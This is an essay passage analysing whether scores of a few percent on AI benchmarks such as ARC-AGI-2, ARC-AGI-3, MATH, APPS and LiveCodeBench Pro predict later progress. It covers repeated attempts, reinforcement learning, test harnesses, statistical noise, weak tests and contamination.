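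The top of the scale is also ambiguous. ARC Prize lists human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, though no single person had to solve them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls this misleading and argues, from the foundation's own technical paper, that the figure should be about 53%. A system that scores 60% is either far below humans or slightly above them, depending on which figure is used. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* similarly calls the model's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "so high and so low" because it is high compared with other AI systems but low compared with humans.

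The significance of a score also depends on the task. A system that solved 3% of the open problems in mathematics would be extraordinary, but an autopilot that landed 97% of flights safely would be too dangerous to use.

A system that solves more problems than another under the same rules is still probably better at problems of that kind, but the scores don't measure how much better. Epoch AI's combined scale partly fixes this by accounting for differences in difficulty. However, the size of its units depends on the assumed shape of the curve that links ability to score, and the straight-line version fitted the data about as well as the logistic one.

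METR's time horizons have this problem too, even though minutes are a real unit. They measure the length of tasks, and there is no agreed way to convert that length into an amount of ability. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe.

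This argument also applies to the sceptic, who described progress as "pretty slow and incremental". Without a unit of ability, "slow" has no more support than "exponential". The argument doesn't affect forecasts of the score itself, because a prediction that a score will go from 3% to 10% can be checked without knowing how much ability the extra seven points represent.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-2

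In early May 2025, a few weeks after the debate, the leaderboard listed o3 at 3.0% on its medium setting, slightly below the 4% in the commenter's reply. The sceptic took this as clear evidence that the best AI was far below human-level general intelligence, and predicted that models would be only somewhat better in two years. The sceptic also recommended watching the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress towards AGI.

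By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest for a commercial model. The best published score was 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July. GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

It is easy to check what the commenter's two points would have predicted. The next table extends three curves through 0.8% and 4%, a year apart, starting from April 2025:

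| Date | Straight line | Fivefold growth a year | Logistic | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6% | 12% | 11% | 37.6% |
| February 2026 | 7% | 15% | 14% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | 8% | 30% | 25% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | 9% | 51% | 36% | 95.8% |

Every curve predicted scores that were far too low, including the exponential one that the sceptic had found hard to take seriously. The comparison is rough, because the first two scores came from low settings and the December 2025 figure leaves out custom systems built on commercial models. Still, the closest guess in the debate came from a commenter who, without using a curve, suggested that models might suddenly learn to solve such puzzles within a generation or two and jump to very high scores, as they had on other benchmarks.

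This outcome refutes the idea that no trend could be inferred from the first scores. They were the start of a rise, and anyone who dismissed them as part of a flat line missed it. The prediction that models would be only somewhat better in two years also looks poor, at least by the measure the sceptic had recommended. But the outcome doesn't show that two points are enough to predict how fast a score will rise, since people who extrapolated from them would have been right about the direction but wrong about the year.

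The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores does not refute the sceptic's claim about general intelligence. Before the rise, the sceptic wrote that even 100% on the benchmark would not show that a system was AGI, and that its makers had designed it for near-term systems to solve. The ARC Prize foundation takes the same view of its newer benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% under one set of test conditions, and repeats that this is not "proof of achieving AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

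The evidence is mixed for the related claim that a high score reflects a narrow skill. In July, GPT-5.6 scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. By the autumn, the leading models had closed that gap, but others had not. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Two systems can evidently have similar scores on one benchmark and perform very differently on another.

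### What the sceptics' view predicts

The most direct test of whether a few percent shows much about what comes next is to compare benchmarks at 3% with equally old benchmarks of the same kind that are still at zero. If it shows little, those at 3% should do no better over the following two years. If they reach 20% much more often, the first few percent does help predict later progress. This test doesn't require choosing a curve.

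If the argument about easy problems is right, annual gains should shrink once those problems run out, and many benchmarks should stay below about 20% for years. On ARC-AGI-2, gains sped up instead. The best score from a commercial model rose by about 35 points in the seven months to December 2025, and by another 47 points in the next two months.

If forecasts from low scores are unreliable because any curve can fit so few points, some should be too high and others too low. The forecasts for ARC-AGI-2 were too low. If most other forecasts from low scores were also too low, that would be a reason to expect faster growth, which is not what sceptics are arguing. To support their case, they need examples of benchmarks where scores seemed likely to rise from 3% to 20% but stayed at 3%.

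If scores reflect narrow skills, systems with high scores should do badly on a new test of similar abilities in an unfamiliar format. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test, and the best models failed it at first. A stronger version of the claim predicts that they will keep failing until developers train them for that format. That prediction is hard to check from outside the companies.

ARC-AGI-2 alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions, because people remember it partly for how quickly its scores rose. A fair count also has to include benchmarks that researchers stopped using after scores stalled at a few percent.

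## The case for judging a rise by what produced it

Extrapolators and sceptics both start from the scores, while a third group first asks why the score went up. The cause may be a better model, extra attempts, the first serious effort on a neglected benchmark, or a change in the test software. Only some of these causes can raise the score again next year.

### Erdil's argument

Ege Erdil made a general case for this view in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil describes two ways to forecast AI. One extrapolates from past performance. The other starts from how hard a task is, judged by how much computation the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to tell a system whether it succeeded.

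Erdil concedes that extending the trend is often more reliable once AI has some minimal competence at a task. He prefers the second method for tasks that AI can't do at all or "can only do very poorly". He gives no threshold between the two cases, so a score of 3% is hard to classify. It is very poor, but a system that solves 30 out of 1,000 contest problems has some competence.

His evidence is mostly historical. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed in an influential economics paper that computers would do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, and deep learning proved them wrong. Later writers described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began to generate text and images. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do leaves out programming, mathematics and question answering.

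These examples show that people often fail to foresee which kinds of task AI will learn. They are weaker evidence about scores on a benchmark that already exists. They are also all failures of one method. The best-known forecast Erdil cites for the other method is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, and that date hasn't arrived.

Erdil's own calculation shows how imprecise the second method can be. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the computation people have already spent on AI (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. But the answer depends heavily on the upper limit,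 and lowering it to 10^36 raises the chance to 50%. A calculation like this can show that a large jump is possible, but it can't be used to predict whether a score of 3% will become 20% next year.

His prediction about the order of progress is easier to check. He expects AI to match people first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient ways of thinking. Contest programming fits that description better than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which rely on intuitions about objects and space. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's system beat the human finalists at AtCoder, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on those games. The order matched his prediction, but the lag was short, as another OpenAI model passed 60% on the games in September.

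The useful part of Erdil's argument for interpreting a single benchmark is its focus on what keeps the score low. Removing an obstacle that blocks most of the problems can raise the score very quickly, but if every problem has its own obstacle, progress on one won't help much with the next.

### A record that nobody had tried hard to beat

MATH is a good example of a single obstacle. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school contests and graded models only on their final answers. The best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9%. It was small and already old, and the team had trained it on school exercises, computer-generated problems and MATH's own training set.

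Larger models did worse, with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scoring 5.2% when given a few examples in its prompt. The team projected that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with up to 540 billion parameters. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) from mathematical web pages and research papers, keeping the formulas intact. Four worked examples in the prompt led the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model answered each problem 64 or 256 times, depending on the model's size, and submitted the most common answer. Voting helps because correct solutions all reach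 the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

The team tested three sizes of model, which makes it possible to separate most of these changes:

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | After mathematical training, one answer | After mathematical training, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

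The largest PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that held the record, but scored only 1.9 points higher. Mathematical training added another 24.8 points, and voting added 16.7. The smallest model with this training beat the largest model without it. Size still helped, and the gap between the smallest and largest models grew from 7.3 points before the training to 19.5 after it.

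The contribution of worked reasoning is harder to isolate, because every model in the table used it. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse when the models wrote out their steps before answering. The next year, the same technique was part of the record-breaking method, so a failed attempt to remove an obstacle doesn't show that the obstacle will last.

The jump surprised Matthew Barnett, who had included MATH in his 2022 bet. He looked through the problems and found many that needed only routine calculation. He mainly concluded that the benchmark was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He also thought the old record was bound to be low because it came from GPT-2. Someone who replied to him went further, arguing that much of the ability had been latent in existing models when Barnett made the bet,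 but Barnett said he hadn't meant that.

The evidence for latent ability is fairly good. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, and it scored 19.1% with a single answer per problem. The published record was therefore little more than a third of what someone could have achieved with an existing product. But PaLM scored only 8.8% before its mathematical training. The ability was latent in the sense that it required no new kind of algorithm, but better prompts alone would not have brought it out.

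Barnett was also mistaken that the record was low because nobody had fine-tuned anything larger than GPT-2 on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which scored 5.6%. Unlike GPT-2, it had not trained on the extra exercises, because OpenAI gave outsiders only limited access to the model. This again suggests that the models lacked mathematical training more than size.

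A forecaster in 2021 could have noticed some of this. The record score came from an old model that had seen little advanced mathematical writing and answered each problem only once. These were good reasons to expect a jump, although they gave little idea of its size. They were also reasons not to expect a second jump of the same kind, because researchers could gain from correcting these shortcomings only once.

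### A hundred attempts instead of one

If a system has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

So a score of 2% becomes 87%. Real gains are much smaller, because the chance of success differs from problem to problem. The next table compares four benchmarks on which a system scores 2% with one attempt:

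| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every problem | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Spread smoothly, with most problems near zero | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| 10% on a fifth of the problems, zero on the rest | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% on one problem in 25, zero on the rest | 4% | 4% | 4% |

(The second row uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how probabilities vary, with parameters 0.1 and 4.9.)

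In the last row, the system nearly always solves its few feasible problems within ten attempts, so further attempts add almost nothing. The rows differ because the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per attempt, flattens as p rises. A problem with a 50% chance can't gain as much from 100 attempts as several problems with small chances can together. For a given average chance per attempt, extra attempts therefore help most when all problems are equally hard for the system.

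Actual results look more like the lower rows than the first. Codex scored 0.02% on APPS with one attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 1,000 attempts would have raised that to 18%, but they raised it to only 3.23%. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 27.6% on MATH with one attempt. Fifteen attempts would have raised that to 99% if all the problems had been equally hard, but Lewkowycz and colleagues found that even 256 attempts solved only 84.5%.

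The true figure is lower still, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. The team inspected a sample of problems that the model answered correctly in only one of 256 attempts and estimated that about 30% of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. They put the corrected score above 68%.

Without an answer key, using voting to choose among 256 attempts gave the same model 43.4%, about half of its uncorrected any-attempt score. Voting also stops improving fairly soon. On MATH, 64 attempts were enough for 97% of the accuracy that the team got from much larger numbers. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt keeps rising after that, but, as with APPS, this helps only someone who can recognise a correct answer.

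If ten attempts raise a score from 2% to 4% and the next 90 add nothing, the system has probably run out of problems it can solve. If every tenfold increase in attempts adds another 15 points, as in the second row after the first ten attempts, many more problems are within reach, and a better model may soon solve them on the first attempt. Two benchmarks can differ in this way even if the system scores 2% on both with a single attempt.

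### Training on rare successes

Reinforcement learning can turn occasional successes into reliable ones. A model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. In one common form, training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. It strongly reinforces an attempt that scores 1 when the average is 0.1. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

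The first few percent can therefore matter a great deal. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 training problems, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, the developer would have about 16 useful problems with at least one success (1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%). With a 3% chance, the developer would have nearly 390 (39%).

Mathematically, the effect on speed is even larger. In the simplest possible model, training adjusts the log-odds of solving a single problem, and moves them in proportion to how much the change helps. The chance of success p then grows at the rate

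dp/dt = c p²(1 − p)²

where c sets the speed of training. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because feedback is scarce when nearly all attempts have the same result. The other is there because a change in log-odds barely moves p when p is close to zero. Under this equation, the rise from 0.1% to 3% takes about 25 times as long as the rise from 3% to 50%. On the ordinary logistic curve, the two stretches take about equally long.

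Real training is probably less lopsided. A model learns from many problems at once, so success on easier ones can help with harder ones, and developers can give rare successes more weight. But the equation helps with a weak point in the case for extrapolation. It suggests that solving 30 problems should make the next 60 easier because the solved problems supply the feedback that the next round of training needs.

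This only works if the successes are spread out. When a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem and makes 16 attempts at each, 39% of problems provide feedback. A model that always solves the same 3% of problems and never solves the others gets the same benchmark score, but no problem provides feedback because all 16 attempts at it have the same result. The results of repeated attempts are therefore a guide to how much feedback is available for reinforcement learning.

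When the score is exactly zero, the equation gives no progress. Developers can respond by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit or first training the model on worked solutions. As an example of the last approach, mathematical training raised the one-answer score of Minerva's smallest version from 1.5% to 14.1%. If all the problems had been equally hard, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts would have risen from 21% to 91%. The real shares would be lower because problems vary in difficulty, as in the table of repeated attempts, but reinforcement learning would still have had far more successes to learn from after this training.

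Competition problems suit this kind of training because a computer can easily check the answers. But Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that 30% of Minerva's correct answers at the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. Training that checks only the answers would reward those too.

Developers can also train a model on generated problems that resemble a benchmark's. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeated over millions of puzzles, the loop could cover the kinds of puzzle in a benchmark so thoroughly that the test no longer requires much adaptation. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's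 Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt contained neither the names nor the benchmark's title. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but much weaker evidence for the loop.

If the foundation is right, some of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came from practice on puzzles of that type. A forecaster could expect a similar rise on any new benchmark whose problems a computer can generate and check, and should expect a smaller rise on other benchmarks.

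### The scoring rule and the test software

ARC-AGI-3 makes it possible to see two more causes at work, because ARC Prize has published its scoring formula and tested the same model with different software. Each of its games has several levels, and a system gets no credit for a level that it doesn't finish. For a finished level, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human player. A small bonus is possible for beating the human count.

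Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, a system that needs 10 times as many actions as the human gets 1%, not 10%. At 3.2 times the human count it gets 10%, and at 2.2 times it gets 20%. A system can double its score on a level by cutting its actions by about 29%, so a steady proportional improvement in efficiency would look like exponential growth. Squaring has less effect in official runs because ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human median for a level, so a finished level usually scores at least about 4%.

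Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that matched human efficiency and cleared one more level of every game each year would score about 7%, 20%, 40%, 67% and 100%. Its yearly gains would grow from 7 points to 33, even though it cleared the same number of new levels each year.

Scores rose much faster than that during 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best model at the March launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In April, the foundation's revised paper listed Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, twice its earlier score. The revision also used a less demanding human baseline, but this can't explain all the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell.

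GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from the standard test conditions, which give every model the same minimal software.

The squaring and the level weights could both have exaggerated this rise, but probably not equally. A system that finished every level at five times the human count would still score about 4%, so the early models, with totals below 1%, must have left most levels unfinished. In five-level games, a score of 0.50% could come from finishing only the first level of four games out of 55 at human speed, or from slowly finishing the first level of every game and the second level of fewer than half.

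At the other end, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it had the software that suited it best. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people. So most of the rise came from finishing more levels. The extra weight on later levels bent the curve upward, while squaring efficiency in the score probably mattered less.

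The choice of software made a larger difference. OpenAI's researchers investigated GPT-5.6's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had a list of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

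With GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested both arrangements itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The company sets how much reasoning the model does before acting, and the results at each setting were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
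|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually raised the score a lot under the Standard harness but hardly mattered under the Provider Adapter. With no extra reasoning, the model did better under the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. This suggests that much of the model's reasoning under the Standard harness went to making up for what the software had discarded. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

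Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. On that comparison, the new model accounts for 55 of the 92 points and the harness for the other 37. As with attempts on APPS, the split could differ if the harness changed first, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that GPT-5.6 would have gained a lot from the harness.

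Other harnesses have produced similar jumps. The Next Web reports that one from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. But a high score on the public games alone proves very little, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

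An earlier experiment shows why the foundation distrusts specialised harnesses. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses from three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. But neither game was among the three the researchers started from, so the result is better evidence that harnesses transfer unpredictably than that they don't transfer at all.

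Keeping a model's reasoning is different from giving it a strategy for one game. OpenAI's ordinary products already kept the reasoning, so the higher scores may be a better guide to what people can do with the model. The Standard harness remains more useful for comparing companies because it puts every model under the same restrictions. A forecaster can use either series but has to stay with one. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) announced that a newer OpenAI model had reached 100%. That would be a gain over Astra of 0.1 points under the Provider Adapter harness, or 37 points under the Standard harness.

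### Which causes can work again

Fixing a neglected starting point produces a one-time gain, as does fixing a harness that discards a model's plans. After Minerva, researchers could still improve the mathematical training data, but they already had the gain from introducing it. Once a harness has brought a score to 99.9%, there is almost no room for further gains on that benchmark. A large gain from either cause is therefore a poor reason to expect another of the same size.

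Extra attempts can raise the score repeatedly, but each further gain tends to take more attempts than the last. In the smoothly spread example, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 15 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 15 more. Reinforcement learning can continue for as long as developers can find problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model masters one set, it may begin to solve some problems in a harder set. The process stalls if every attempt at the harder problems fails.

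Extrapolators can reasonably reply that researchers keep finding new one-time improvements, and that these can add up to a steady trend across many benchmarks, so a forecaster may not need to know which one comes next. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that making a model write out its reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of how OpenAI trained o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to end up inside models in the same way.

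The reply is weaker for a single benchmark. A trend across dozens of benchmarks averages over many improvements, but a rise from 1% to 3% on one benchmark may come from a single change. If that change was a better harness, the next rise has to come from something else, and its timing has little to do with how fast the first one happened.

Growth in computing power is the most dependable of the repeatable causes. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. Developers can use this growth for larger models, longer training or more reinforcement learning, and as computation gets cheaper they can also run more attempts.

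The PaLM results give a rough idea of what size alone can do. The MATH score rose from 1.5% to 4.4% and then to 8.8%, a total of about 7 points, over two steps that each multiplied the number of parameters by seven to nine. At Epoch AI's growth rate, those two steps would have taken a little under three years if all the extra computation had gone into size. After the mathematical training, the same two steps raised the score by nearly 20 points, from 14.1% to 27.6% and then to 33.6%, even though the largest model had seen less than a quarter as much of the mathematical text as the middle one.

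## Whether the first few percent is real

On a benchmark of 100 problems, a rise from 1% to 3% means two more solved problems. Extrapolating from that rise assumes that the new system would also do better on a different 100 problems of the same kind. It might not, because luck, faulty tests and leaked answers can each produce a change this small.

### How much of a rise chance can explain

The log-odds gain from 1% to 3% is 1.12 for a benchmark of any size, but its precision depends on the number of problems. If the problems are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the gain (its typical error from chance) is roughly

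√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the numbers of problems that the old system solved and failed, and c and d are the same numbers for the new system. With 100 problems, this is √(1/1 + 1/99 + 1/3 + 1/97), or 1.16. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about −1.2 to 3.4. That range includes zero, which would mean no progress, and it even includes a decline.

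If the test has 1,000 problems and the systems solve 10 and 30 of them, the standard error falls to 0.37 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.8. The progress is then very unlikely to be luck, but its speed is still uncertain. On a logistic curve, the log-odds have to rise by 2.09 to get from 3% to 20%. That takes 1.9 years at 1.12 a year, but could take anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 years at rates within the interval.

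| Problems | Solved by the old and new systems | 95% interval for the yearly gain | Years from 3% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 3 | −1.2 to 3.4 | 0.6 to never |
| 300 | 3 and 9 | −0.2 to 2.4 | 0.9 to never |
| 1,000 | 10 and 30 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 50 and 150 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

A benchmark needs about 420 problems before the interval excludes zero. Even then, the projected dates are less certain than they look, because the calculation treats the current 3% as exact. If luck raised that score, the true gain is smaller and the distance to 20% is longer, and both make the forecast too early.

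The formula treats the two results as independent, but both systems attempt the same problems, so knowing which ones each system solved can narrow the interval somewhat. If the new system solves all 10 of the old system's problems and 20 others, the interval for 1,000 problems narrows to about 0.6 to 1.6. With 100 problems and the same kind of overlap, it narrows to −0.5 to 2.7, which still includes zero.

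The best published score is also biased upward because it is the highest of many results. Suppose 20 systems each have an independent 1% chance of solving each problem on a 100-problem test. Any one system has an 8% chance of solving three or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 81%. The record could therefore rise from 1% to 3% just because more groups ran the test. Real systems tend to solve the same easy problems, so lucky records are rarer than in this example.

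### LiveCodeBench Pro

Scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a contest-programming benchmark, can depend heavily on a handful of problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems collected up to 25 April 2025 from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the IOI and its national selection contests, and a few other university contests. The team left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. They saved each problem as soon as it appeared in a live contest, before anyone had posted a solution.

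International olympiad medallists labelled the problems by the algorithms they require and by whether they depend mostly on knowledge, step-by-step logic or one clever observation. They also examined 125 failed programs from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants of similar strength. o3-mini made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans, and 25 fewer in implementation logic.

LiveCodeBench Pro bases its difficulty levels on human results. Codeforces rates each problem on the same Elo scale as its contestants, and a contestant whose rating equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it. LiveCodeBench Pro counts problems rated up to 2,000 as easy, those above 2,000 and up to 3,000 as medium, and those above 3,000 as hard. According to Zheng and colleagues, more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard problems.

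In June 2025, all 20 models in the paper scored 0.0% on the hard problems. The strongest, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. Allowing o4-mini ten attempts instead of one, with medium reasoning effort, raised its overall rating from 1,793 to 2,334, but it still solved no hard problem. The models had to write their programs without running them. OpenAI reported a higher rating, 2,719, for o4-mini with tools and several attempts.

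A score of 0.0% from every model might suggest that hard problems require some ability that the models lacked altogether. But the Elo scale predicts scores close to zero anyway. A contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

which is another logistic curve. Zheng and colleagues estimated a rating of 2,116 for o4-mini-high. The ratings for later models in the next table come from Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, an unofficial page that collects published scores:

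| Model | Rating | Chance on a problem rated 3,000 | Chance on a problem rated 3,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2,116 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,439 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,887 | 34% | 5% |

The 2025 score of zero was therefore equally compatible with steady improvement that had not yet reached the hard problems and with the lack of an ability needed to solve them.

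The first large score on hard problems came within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, above the 14% the median expert in its survey had predicted for 2026. According to a reader's comment below the institute's post, the set had 15 hard problems, so the model solved five. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%.

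The model seems to have done much worse on another quarter's problems. Wizwand, an unofficial leaderboard, appears to list GPT-5.2 at 5.9% on the hard problems from the first quarter of 2025, which works out to one problem out of 17. The percentages on its page fit 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard problems, and the total of 166 matches the size that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on training a smaller model, gives for that quarter's set.

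If GPT-5.2 were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap this unusual about 8% of the time, so the gap could be luck. GPT-5.2 solved 6 of the 32 problems across both sets, or 19%, with an interval of about 7% to 36%. Leaked solutions probably don't explain the higher score, because the first-quarter problems had been online longer and leaks should have helped more on those.

The same commenter points out that before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems (6.7%), but together they had solved three different problems (20%). GPT-5.2 added only two problems to that total, so the commenter concludes that AI had improved less than the jump in the best score suggested.

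This comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2 because it sets one model against the combined successes of four. The overlap is more useful as evidence about the earlier scores. The four models' successes were spread over three problems, so several hard problems were probably already just within reach. That is a better sign for future scores than four successes on one problem, which might have been much easier than the rest.

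Fifteen problems are still too few to be sure that GPT-5.2 was better than any one of its predecessors at hard problems. By the commenter's figures, it solved the one problem that a given earlier model had solved, plus four others. If two equally good systems had different results on four problems, one of them would solve all four, and the other none, one time in eight. But GPT-5.2's results on other benchmarks make a real improvement much more likely than this calculation alone suggests.

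Hard-level scores are also missing for many models. Wizwand, for example, appears to list none for 17 of its 33 entries. If developers are more likely to omit hard-level scores when a model scores zero, the published scores will be higher on average than the full set of results.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A program can also pass every test and still be wrong. Unlike APPS, LiveCodeBench Pro has some protection against this, because Codeforces lets contestants try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, and the final tests include every input that exposes a mistake.

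DeepMind's paper *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* measured the problem. On each of several benchmarks, the researchers picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had supposedly solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. The benchmarks included HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises from the Codex paper, and CodeContests, DeepMind's own collection of contest problems.

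| Benchmark | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% |

The researchers made the added tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly, and keeping the new inputs for which 30 correct programs gave the same output. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes CodeContests+, a later version whose makers replaced the original tests with better ones, which they generated and validated automatically.

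If 60% of passing programs were wrong on the competition problems in APPS, Codex's score of 3.23% with 1,000 attempts would fall to about 1.3%. This correction is rough because the 60% comes from only 50 programs, which gives an interval of about 45% to 74%, and the true share probably depends on the model and the number of attempts.

Extra attempts are likely to make the inflation worse. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in 2,000 of its wrong programs happens to pass the tests. It gets credit 0.05% of the time with one attempt and 39% of the time with 1,000. DeepMind's audit of APPS used 10,000 programs per problem, so its 60% may be too high for one-attempt scores, but scores from 1,000 attempts deserve more suspicion than scores from one.

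Weak tests don't necessarily distort the growth rate. If 60% of passing programs are wrong in both years, a recorded rise from 1% to 3% corresponds to a real rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, which is still a tripling. But on a logistic curve, reaching a real 20% would take about 2.7 more years, rather than the 1.9 years projected from the recorded scores.

### Problems that models have already seen

Contamination can produce a rise even when the tests grade every answer correctly. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, a model that has memorised the solutions to 20 gains two percentage points. Newer models usually have more recent training data, which is more likely to include problems from a fixed public set.

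Horace He, who helped create APPS, gave an early warning in March 2023. He tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest Codeforces problems, and it solved all 10 from before 2021 but none of the 10 recent ones. If the problems' age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the older problems would be less than 1 in 180,000.

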